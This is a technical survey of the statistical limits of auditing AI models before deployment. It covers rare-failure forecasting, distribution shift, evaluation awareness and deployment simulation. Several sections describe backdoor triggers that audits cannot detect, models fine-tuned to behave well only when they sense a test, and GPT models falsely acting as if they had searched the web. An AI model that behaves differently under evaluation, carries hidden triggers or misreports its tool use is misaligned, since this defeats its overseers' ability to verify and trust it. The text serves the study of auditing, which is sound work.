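*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) finds that the method typically overestimates risk, which is safer than underestimating it. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trace this bias to how the method places its highest scores. It assumes that one request in 1,001 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores, but the average on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. The error is smaller for lower scores, so the fitted line makes risk seem to grow faster than it does. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts of the riskiest harmful request were too low only 34% of the time.

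The forecast can be much too low if the test misses an entire kind of failure. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such request, in which case the ten highest scores contain no information about the trick. A deployment with 100,000 requests would include about ten that use it.

Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't rely on the usual overestimate as a safety margin.

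### Training models to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common requests reveal nothing about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce

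Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

The sum runs over the highest deployment scores, and the weights wⱼ determine how much each deployment size counts.

A model could make the forecasts more accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a request's risk score.

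The first experiment was a game in which a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training that only lowered the risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so a developer would have little need for a forecast afterwards.

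In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training for better performance. When the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, the factor rose to 52 for the training and 26 for ordinary training.

A gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on the WildChat messages by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. In all these experiments, the new requests were of the same kinds as those used in training, so the results give no assurance about a kind of failure that was also missing from the training set.

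### Traffic of a kind never seen

A random sample can show how much traffic belongs to kinds of request that the sample missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the share of traffic that belongs to unseen kinds is

number of kinds that appear exactly once / number of requests in the sample

Suppose an auditor sorts 10,000 requests by topic and finds 120 topics that appear only once. The estimated share of future requests on topics missing from the sample is then 120 / 10,000, or about 1.2%. In a billion requests, that comes to 12 million.

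Removing one request at a time from the sample shows why this works. A request's topic disappears from the sample only if that request was its sole example. This is true for 120 of the 10,000 requests, so 1.2% of them would have had a topic new to an auditor who had seen the other 9,999.

According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error of the estimate is at most about 0.62/n for a sample of n requests. For 10,000 requests, this gives a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is weaker and allows an error of 5.1 points, so the true share could be as high as 6.3%.

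The estimate is least reliable when the unseen share is tiny. If every observed topic appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though there may still be unseen topics. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can always estimate a small unseen share to within a given percentage of its true value.

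The estimate also depends on how the auditor defines a kind. If each of the small model's 1,048,576 equally likely requests counts as its own kind, a sample of 10,000 gives an estimate of about 99%. If there are only two kinds, requests that mention a weapon and requests that don't, the estimate is zero. Neither figure measures how often the model fails on unseen kinds, since the model may follow its rule on all of them.

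In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to kinds of failure. They estimate the probability that the next response will contain a failure unlike any seen before. A developer can, for example, count a failure as new if no existing fix would prevent it.

Developers also want to check the estimate as they go and stop testing once it is low enough. This makes an ordinary confidence bound unreliable, because a lucky run of tests can trigger the stop. Li and colleagues avoid the problem with an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the probability of a new kind of failure is below some value u. Each test multiplies the stake by

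1 + λ(u − y)

where y is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. As with the certificates of He and colleagues, reaching 20 supports the claim with at most a 5% chance of error, no matter when the developer stops.

With u at 1% and λ at 1, the gambler reaches the threshold after 302 tests without a new kind of failure. The full method needs more tests because it averages over many bet sizes and starting times. On records of real coding agents, the full method gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound that is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

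## When deployment requests come from a different distribution

A bound from a random sample, such as 0.03% after 10,000 matching responses, applies only to the mismatch rate on the test distribution. If exceptions to the description make up a larger share of users' requests, the same model can depart from the description much more often. In the simplest case, each deployment request is still an independent draw, but from a distribution Q instead of the test distribution P.

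### How far a test result carries over

Suppose no request is more than C times as common in deployment as in the test, so that Q(x) ≤ C · P(x) for every request x. Adding this up over the set E of all exceptions gives

Q(E) ≤ C · P(E)

P and Q are the distributions of requests in testing and in deployment, and E is the set of requests where the description doesn't match the model's behaviour. P(E) and Q(E) are then the mismatch rates in testing and in deployment. The smallest C that guarantees Q(E) ≤ C · P(E) for every possible E is the maximum *density ratio* of Q to P. If a description has a mismatch rate of 0.1% in testing and C is 50, the rate in deployment is at most 5%.

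Total variation distance gives another limit. No event's probability can differ by more than this distance, and "the request is an exception" is an event. Therefore

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.05, the same description has a mismatch rate of at most 5.1% in deployment. Srivastava uses this reasoning for an auditor who has only an approximation of the deployment distribution.

The worst cases can occur. Suppose the small model has 1,049 exceptions, about 0.1% of its requests, and all requests are equally likely in the test. If users send each exception 50 times as often as the auditor did, the mismatch rate is 5%. If the exceptions instead gain 5 percentage points of the traffic at the expense of other requests, the rate is 5.1%.

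More testing lowers the density-ratio limit much more than the total variation limit. If the auditor shows that the test rate is only 0.01%, the first falls to 0.5%, but the second falls only to 5.01%. But a single request that becomes 1,000 times as common raises C to at least 1,000, even if the request is still so rare that the total variation distance hardly changes.

### Requests the test could not contain

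Suppose every test request is in English but 30% of users write in other languages. Those users' requests have probability zero in the test, so no finite C exists. The total variation distance is at least 0.3, so the other limit is at least 30%.

If every deployment request begins with a system prompt that the auditor never used, the audit and deployment distributions have no requests in common. The total variation distance between them is then 1, and neither bound rules out a mismatch rate of 100%. The system prompt may make no difference to the model's responses, but tests without it can't confirm that assumption.

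An auditor can't learn either quantity from the test data, because the test requests are drawn from P and don't depend on Q. Even a sample of deployment requests may not help much. If all of the small model's requests are equally likely in both distributions, two samples of 10,000 will have only about 95 requests in common. Someone comparing the samples directly would think the two identical distributions were almost entirely different.

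The auditor could sort requests by topic and compare how common each topic is in the two distributions. This gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance, since two distributions with the same topic proportions can still differ within each topic.

### Two models that pass the same test

In a February 2026 preprint, Srivastava calculates how badly an auditor can misjudge deployment from test results. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that responds identically except to certain *triggers*. Triggers make up a share ε of test requests and a larger share δ of deployment requests. Each response has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the unsafe model's average losses on triggers and on other requests. The auditor sees the model's responses to m random test requests and estimates its average loss in deployment.

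1. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the test contains no trigger. The responses are then the same whichever model the auditor has.
2. In deployment, the average losses of the two models differ by at least δL.
3. Any estimate is at least δL/2 away from one of the two true values.
4. If both models are equally likely and the test contains no trigger, the estimate is closer to the wrong value at least half of the time.

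Multiplying these together shows that, for at least one of the two models, the auditor's expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose triggers make up one test request in 100,000 and 20% of deployment requests, and L is 1. After 10,000 test requests, the bound is 0.2/4 × 0.905, or about 0.045. This bound is conservative because it counts errors only when the estimate is closer to the wrong value. An auditor who sees no trigger and guesses halfway between the two values is off by 0.1 whichever value is correct. Counting all errors doubles the bound to about 0.09.

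The transfer bounds give no useful limit in this example, because the density ratio is at least 20,000, and multiplying a test limit of 0.03% by 20,000 gives 600%. More tests lower Srivastava's bound, which falls to 0.0025 after 300,000 requests, when the auditor has a 95% chance of having seen a trigger.

Deployment requests can differ from test requests without anyone intending it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested with very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

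### How a trigger can be rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava also considers an auditor who chooses each query in light of earlier responses. If the triggers are scattered at random, no strategy with m queries can guarantee an expected error below

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This formula uses the trigger's share of test requests, not deployment requests. With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 0.000002, which is too small to matter.

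Srivastava explains why it has to be so small. Triggers scattered at random make up, on average, the same share ε of every distribution, including the deployment distribution. So for triggers to be rare in tests but common in use, something has to connect the deployment traffic to them.

In Srivastava's cryptographic construction, each request has two parts, and the model misbehaves if applying a secret function to the second part gives the first. Random test requests almost never match in this way. In deployment, someone with the function's key makes every request match, so δ is 1. The construction works only if the auditor can't compute the function. Otherwise, the auditor could choose any second part, calculate the matching first part, and trigger the misbehaviour.

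If every deployment request contained a password the auditor didn't know, such as a random 128-bit string, a model could misbehave whenever that string appeared. A company's confidential system prompt could have the same effect by accident.

White-box access lets an auditor look for triggers with a *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe makes mistakes, but the auditor can correct for them if their rates are known. If the probe recognises a share α₁ of triggers and correctly passes a share α₀ of other requests, and it flags a share q of all requests, then the true share of triggers is

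(q − (1 − α₀)) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

For example, if both accuracies are 90% and the probe flags 26% of requests, triggers make up 20% of all requests. About 29,000 random deployment requests are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

Srivastava also gives a sample size for estimating the total risk, but the proof relies on a faulty correction for the losses. If triggers make up 10% of requests and the true loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the correction would give an estimated trigger loss of 0.56 with the same probe. The estimate of trigger frequency is sound, but it requires a random sample of deployment requests, which an auditor may not have before release.

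### Two worlds with the same audit record

A related argument concerns the decision to deploy. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, apply it to updates of AI agents. It has three premises:

- The auditor decides on the basis of the audit record alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers.
- There are two possible worlds that produce the same audit records with the same probabilities.
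- Deployment is safe in one world and harmful in the other.

It follows that the auditor deploys with the same probability in both worlds. If the auditor abstains with probability r, the remaining probability 1 − r is divided between deploying, which is wrong in the harmful world, and holding the update back, which is wrong in the safe one. At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of at least

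(1 − r) / 2

An auditor who abstains 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. Only an auditor who always abstains can avoid errors in both.

Behera and Payal acknowledge that this is a standard statistical argument. They built 272 pairs of simulated worlds with identical records and opposite outcomes. Each of nine decision rules made the same decision in both worlds of every pair. This confirms that they built the pairs correctly but does not show how often such pairs occur in practice.

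Data gathered after deployment can distinguish the worlds. Behera and Payal tested a monitor that records whether each outcome was harmful and which group of users it affected. With 20,000 attempted observations per run, the monitor usually reached the right decision in each of the 272 pairs. A harder experiment varied the size of the affected group, the share of outcomes the monitor could observe, and how far the rate of harm was from the permitted 15%. Only 4 of the 18 combinations gave reliable decisions within 20,000 observations. The monitor's guarantee also assumes that outcomes are independent and that each group's rate of harm stays the same.

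### Whether the set of possible models is rich enough

The argument has no force if the second world is impossible. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the corresponding assumption about models openly. The theorem has these premises:

- An evaluation covers a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being evaluated.
- The possible models include two that behave identically throughout the evaluation and differently outside it.

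The conclusion that no evaluation result can tell those two models apart follows almost directly from the last premise. The other two premises mainly make that one plausible. Santos-Grueiro presents the conclusion as conditional and notes that it assumes no other constraint fixes what the model does outside the evaluation.

To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently without that signal. This behaviour was trained in deliberately, as were the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, so neither paper shows how often training produces such a model unintentionally.

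A preference for simple explanations is one constraint that might exclude them. A *simplicity prior* gives each description of k bits a weight of 2^(−k) before any tests. Adding "in tests" to the small model's rule, "Refuse malware or weapons", makes it nine characters longer, including the space. At eight bits per character, the longer rule takes 72 more bits, and the prior makes it about 5 × 10^21 times less likely. In a code based on a good language model, at roughly one bit per character, it is only about 500 times less likely.

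So the answer depends heavily on the code. Both rules predict the same response to every test request, so however many requests the auditor sends, the second rule stays as unlikely relative to the first as it was at the start.

A simplicity prior also favours the plain rule less than it seems to when the location of a possible exception is unknown. Each version of the small model with one exception takes 20 more bits to describe than the plain rule, so it has about a millionth of the weight. But there are about a million such versions, so together they have about as much weight as the plain rule, ignoring the few bits needed to specify that there is an exception.

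All of this assumes that training tends to produce models with short descriptions in the auditor's code, which nobody has shown. The compression bounds for language models don't show it either, because they limit errors only on new data of the same kind as the training data.

Knowing how a model was trained could rule out more candidates. An auditor who could repeat the training exactly would have only one candidate left, but would still have to run that model on deployment requests or understand how it works.

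Partial training records can make some candidate rules unlikely. A model trained before anyone wrote a certain password can't have learned that exact password from its data, though it may still respond unusually to something the password has in common with text it has seen. But if training rewarded good behaviour only in situations that look like tests, the records give little reason to prefer the rule "behave well" to "behave well in tests".

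### Ruling out some decisions

Stronger assumptions about an agent can rule out some of its possible decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and always chooses the decision with the highest expected score. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed the agent. They then work out which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

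The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed environment, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among these patients, A works half the time and B always works. The AI will now treat patients who all take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to this level.

Nobody has observed what happens when the drug changes the blood pressure of the other 60%. The AI might expect B to work for all of them and A for none. B's expected advantage would then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it expected the reverse, the advantage would be 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Both expectations fit the observations, so the observer can't exclude either treatment.

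If 80% of patients had already had this blood pressure and the success rates were the same, the advantage would lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. As with the density ratio, observations are more useful when the new situation was already common.

This works because the observer knows exactly what the second drug does. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows that something about certain variables has changed, but not what, the observer can't exclude any decision. Data on the new environment's inputs can help the observer exclude decisions again, but in the medical example, knowing that 90% of a new group of older patients have this blood pressure is not enough to exclude a treatment.

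The bounds also depend on knowing the agent's goal. They become wider if the agent pursues something closely related to the observed score, and they exclude nothing if its goal could be anything. This method can't rule out an agent that seeks a high score only during tests, because such an agent would violate the assumptions.

### How well models recognise tests

A model can treat tests and real use differently only if its input contains some sign of which is which. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from this:

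V ≤ √(2I)

I is the average information, in nats, that an input gives about whether it comes from a test or from deployment, assuming both are equally likely beforehand. If I is 0.005, the total variation distance V between the model's responses in tests and in deployment is at most 0.1, so the share of refusals, or of any other kind of response, can differ by at most 10 percentage points. More realistic tests lower I, which tightens this limit for any model, however it was trained.

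Current tests are easy for language models to recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each model, they selected up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. They report the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

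AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2 × 0.11), or about 0.53, between test and real-use transcripts. At that distance, the total variation bound on the mismatch rate is above 50%.

Some of this may reflect writing style. In one experiment, every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. The study also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

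*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple probes on internal activations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

The difference is even clearer in OpenAI's data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts in a separate conversation. It labelled at least 98.9% of each type of traditional test as an evaluation, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The probability of this label differs by more than 93 percentage points between the tests and real conversations, so the total variation distance is at least 0.93. The corresponding limit on the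 mismatch rate in deployment is practically 100%.

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious cues to recognise tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Without being asked, it also reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the type, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that recognises every test may still behave the same way in tests as in deployment, but the bounds can't establish that it does.

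### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can reduce the difference between P and Q by drawing tests from real traffic. Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*:

1. Choose random conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use another model to count each kind of misbehaviour in these responses.
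4. After the release, count the same kinds in real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started using this method alongside its other pre-release checks.

Williams and colleagues evaluated the simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests made from difficult prompts, using only the kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Where both methods applied, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

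Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption that nothing would change for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and its average score was no better. It did better on substantial changes, beating that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation's worst prediction concerned some GPT-5 models that used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if they had searched the web. It predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. So tests drawn from the right conversations can still differ from deployment if the model's tools work differently.

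The simulated conversations looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2. It labelled conversations as evaluations, reasoned that it was in an alignment test, and reasoned about its oversight, each at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic. Similar rates on three measures are encouraging, but they can't prove that the two distributions are close.

Testing agents that use tools requires a more elaborate simulation, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then had a model pick out the real session, a task on which random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The model chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time when the simulator had access to the original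 session, a copy of the code, earlier tool responses and read-only network services, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

### How much traffic changes

The same study gives some evidence of how much a change in traffic matters. The researchers had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, in the same simulated environment. The largest difference in the rate of any misbehaviour was a factor of about 2.5. Some conversations must therefore have been at least 2.5 times as common in one set as in the other (a density ratio of 2.5 or more in at least one direction). The ratio could be far higher for conversations that had little effect on these rates.

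Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one release to the next, though the largest changes came between releases. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations instead of sampling from longer periods, as they did.

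Older conversations gave worse predictions. WildChat, the public collection used in some of the forecasts of rare failures, contains conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Age may not be the only reason, because WildChat users had also agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free access. OpenAI found that predictions worsened most where use had changed most since then, especially for technical tasks and agents.

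These comparisons measure how traffic affects a few misbehaviour rates, not how much the traffic changed. If users moved to entirely new topics and the model misbehaved as often on those as on the old ones, the rates would stay the same.

Old conversations also can't include requests that become possible only with a new model or tool. Williams and colleagues therefore caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

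## Dependent and adaptive traffic, and the guarantees that still hold

In real use, deployment requests often depend on each other, although requests that come from a different distribution can still be independent. A user's next message depends on the model's last response, and an agent's next input depends on the result of its last action. When requests are dependent, some of the earlier guarantees need a larger sample and others fail.

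### Many responses from few conversations

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 responses from 500 independent conversations of 20 turns each. If the description mispredicts one turn, it is more likely to mispredict others in the same conversation, because they share a topic and a system prompt. Let ρ be the correlation between mismatches on two turns of the same conversation. Then n responses from conversations of m turns each are worth only

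n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent responses, a number known as the *effective sample size*. The divisor is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average, since each turn shares some of its variation with m − 1 others. With ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, and the 10,000 responses are worth about 1,490 independent ones. At a mismatch rate of 1%, this correlation means that if one turn is a mismatch, any other turn in the conversation has a 31% chance of being one too.

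If 100 of the 10,000 responses are mismatches, the 95% margin of error grows from about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Longer conversations would hardly help, because with 500 conversations the effective sample size stays below 500/0.3, or about 1,667, however many turns each one has. Ten thousand separate single-turn conversations would give an effective sample size of 10,000.

An auditor usually has to estimate ρ from the mismatches, which is impossible if the sample contains none. Counting conversations avoids the problem. If none of the 500 contains a mismatch, then with 95% confidence at most 0.6% of all such conversations contain one. The mismatch rate per turn can't be higher than that, whereas 10,000 independent responses with no mismatches would give a bound of 0.03%. Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent draws for the same reason.

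### Errors over a long run

An agent that writes software may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. Suppose a description mispredicts each step with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong prediction in 500 steps is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

Errors average 0.5 per run whether or not they are independent, but dependence changes how many runs contain errors. If errors come in groups of ten, about 5% of runs contain any. If no run contains more than one, 50% of runs contain an error, the maximum possible at an error rate of 0.1% per step.

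To keep the chance of any error in a run below 1%, however the steps depend on each other, the error rate per step has to be at most 0.002%. Confirming such a rate takes about 150,000 independent steps without a mismatch. The auditor could instead test 300 complete runs, which also contain 150,000 steps. If every step in all 300 runs matches the description, at most 1% of runs contain an error, and the steps within a run don't have to be independent.

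### Predicting a whole run in advance

These figures assume that the reader learns what the agent did at each step before predicting the next. Someone who predicts the whole run in advance has to base each prediction on earlier predictions. After one error, the later predictions may concern a situation that the agent never reaches.

The same problem occurs in *imitation learning*, which trains a program to copy an expert from recordings. In an audit, the expert is the audited model, and the learner is a predictor fitted to the model's recorded runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a learner with an error rate of ε in the expert's situations can make as many as

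T²ε

mistakes on average over T steps of its own. If the learner could return to the expert's path after every step, the average would be only Tε.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence, basing each prediction on the one before. With two possible values, a mistake can make every later prediction wrong until a second mistake cancels it. At an error rate of 0.1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 1.2 wrong predictions in 50 steps and 92 in 500, about 75 times as many errors in a run ten times as long. With the true value supplied after each step, the average would be 0.05 errors in 50 steps and 0.5 in 500.

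The growth is only linear if mistakes have short-lived effects and the learner is accurate in the situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train the learner again, and repeat.

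The method outperformed earlier ones at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. An auditor could use it by querying the model in situations that the predictor's own mistakes lead to. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a learner that can query the expert does no better than one that only copies recordings.

### Testing on responses that the model did not write

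Many alignment tests use a fixed set of stored responses, and may ask the model to judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that these tests miss errors that appear only when a model writes its own continuation. For example, a model might respond to an unclear request by asking what the user means. If neither stored response asks a question, the test can't measure how often the model would ask one.

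Razeghi compares the average loss on the model's own responses with the average loss on the stored ones. For a loss between 0 and L, these averages differ by at most 2L times the total variation distance between the two distributions of responses. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for such a loss, but even without it the limit allows almost any difference, because a language model hardly ever reproduces a stored paragraph word for word and the distance is therefore close to 1. Razeghi reports no experiments, which leaves open how large the difference usually is.

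Conversations make the problem worse, because each response affects the requests that follow. Even the deployment simulation of Williams and colleagues can't show a problem that develops over several of the new model's responses, because the previous model wrote all the earlier turns.

### Users who try again

Suppose a description says that a model refuses weapon requests, but the model complies with 1% of them, independently for each wording. A user who rewords a refused request up to 100 times has a success chance of

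1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If users stop as soon as they succeed, each sends about 63 requests and succeeds about 0.63 times on average, so the mismatch rate over all requests is still exactly 1%. An auditor who measured only this rate on real traffic would not notice that most persistent users get what they want. To estimate the share of users who ever succeed, the auditor has to sample users.

The mismatch rate rises when users repeat requests that produced a mismatch. If the small model has 10,486 scattered exceptions, someone who tries random requests will find one after about 100 attempts. If that person then sends the same request 900 more times, about 90% of their traffic will be mismatches. A test on random requests would still correctly measure a rate of 1%.

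### Systems that choose among outputs

Software can have the same effect as a persistent user. Suppose a system generates 100 independent responses to each request, a scoring model picks one, and 1% of single responses contradict the description. The chosen response contradicts it about 63% of the time if the scoring model ranks such responses highest, and almost never if it ranks them lowest. The rate for single responses is therefore not enough to predict the rate for chosen responses.

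*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, August 2026) studies this problem for design tasks in chemistry, materials science and machine learning. Because experiments are expensive, researchers often use a *surrogate*, a model that predicts their results. The surrogate scores many candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest score. Even if the surrogate greatly overestimates only a few candidates, those may be exactly the ones the search picks.

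One of their tasks was to choose among 1,152 configurations of a machine-learning program. They had trained a model with each configuration, so they knew the true results. A cautious surrogate overrated 4.8% of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. The target was to pick such a candidate at most 1% of the time when choosing among 100. An audit of random candidates can guarantee this only if the surrogate overrates at most 0.01% of them by that much, so this surrogate failed the audit. Yet the measured failure rate among the candidates it picked was 0.000.

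Ma and Zhao propose auditing the selection instead. In each round, the auditor draws a new group of candidates, lets the surrogate pick one, and checks the chosen candidate by experiment. They calculate that about 300 rounds are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the same number as for a rule fixed before a random sample is drawn. They used 15,000 rounds in their own experiment to measure the rates to three decimal places.

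An audit of random candidates can also miss a dangerous surrogate. Two surrogates built by the same method overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to choose from 1,000 candidates, the first never picked an overrated candidate and the second always did.

The 300 rounds certify only that the surrogate doesn't overestimate the candidates it picks by too much. Certifying that each pick is also close to the best in its group of N candidates can take on the order of N times as many experiments. Ma and Zhao prove that no audit design can avoid this in the worst case.

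Ma and Zhao did not test language models, but the same kind of audit would work for a system that chooses among responses. The auditor sends random requests through the whole system and checks only the responses it returns. A new scoring model requires a new audit, even if the model that writes the responses hasn't changed. In their experiments, repeating an audit after the goal of the search changed took 120 evaluations, as many as the original audit, and all 24 renewed certificates held.

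### A limit on mistakes for any sequence

Some guarantees hold for every possible sequence of requests. Suppose one of the 2^200 descriptions of 200 bits predicts all of a model's responses correctly, but nobody knows which one. A predictor can then use the *halving algorithm*:

1. For each request, predict the response that most of the remaining descriptions predict.
2. Observe the model's actual response.
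3. Discard every description that predicted a different one.

Whenever the predictor is wrong, at least half of the remaining descriptions were wrong too, and the predictor discards them. After M mistakes, at most 2^(200−M) descriptions remain. The correct description always remains, so

2^(200−M) ≥ 1, and therefore M ≤ 200

The predictor makes at most 200 mistakes, even if an opponent chooses every request to make it fail. Nick Littlestone introduced the study of such *mistake bounds* in 1988. The 200-mistake limit depends on the majority vote, because a predictor that followed just one of the remaining descriptions might discard only that one after each mistake, and could be wrong 2^200 − 1 times.

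Two hundred mistakes are 2% of 10,000 requests, slightly more than the 1.4% that the Occam bound gives for a fitted 200-bit description, but only 0.002% of ten million requests.

The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. If users ask about recipes for a year and then about weapons, the predictor can make most of its mistakes in the first week of weapon requests. Like a mismatch rate, the bound does not measure how serious each mistake is. The predictor must see the true response after every prediction, so it can't forecast a year of behaviour on the day of release.

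The computation is also infeasible, because the predictor would have to evaluate about 10^60 descriptions for each request. Sometimes there may be no faster way. For example, the halving algorithm would make at most 128 mistakes on the cipher-based model described earlier, but no known practical method can predict that model's behaviour.

If no 200-bit description is exactly right, the predictor can give every description a weight and halve the weight of those that are wrong instead of discarding them. Each mistake by the weighted majority then removes at least a quarter of the total weight. If the best description makes m mistakes, the predictor makes at most about

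2.41 × (m + 200)

For a description that is wrong on 100 of 10,000 requests, this limit is about 720.

### Monitoring traffic as it arrives

Another kind of guarantee bounds the average risk of requests that users have already sent. Let pₜ be the probability that the model's response to request t will contradict a fixed description, given everything that happened before that request. Users may react to earlier responses, so pₜ can change from one request to the next.

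For the proof, imagine a score that starts at 1. Each match multiplies the score by e^(pₜ), and a mismatch sets it to 0. The average multiplier is

(1 − pₜ) e^(pₜ) ≤ 1

so the score never grows on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative score like this has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following therefore holds at every moment until the first mismatch:

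(p₁ + … + pₙ) / n ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

The right-hand side is the same as for n independent requests, which is 0.03% for 10,000 requests at 95% confidence. Limits that hold simultaneously at all times form a *confidence sequence*, so the operator can check them after every response without weakening them. A similar argument covers samples with mismatches. If the auditor tunes it beforehand for about 100 mismatches in 10,000 requests, the limit is about 1.3%, close to the Chernoff bound for independent requests.

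This limit does not cover request number 10,001, which may be the first in a new language. It also adds little when the model always gives the same response to the same request and an opponent has planned every request. Nothing is then random, so each pₜ is either 0 or 1, and their average is the mismatch rate that the auditor observed.

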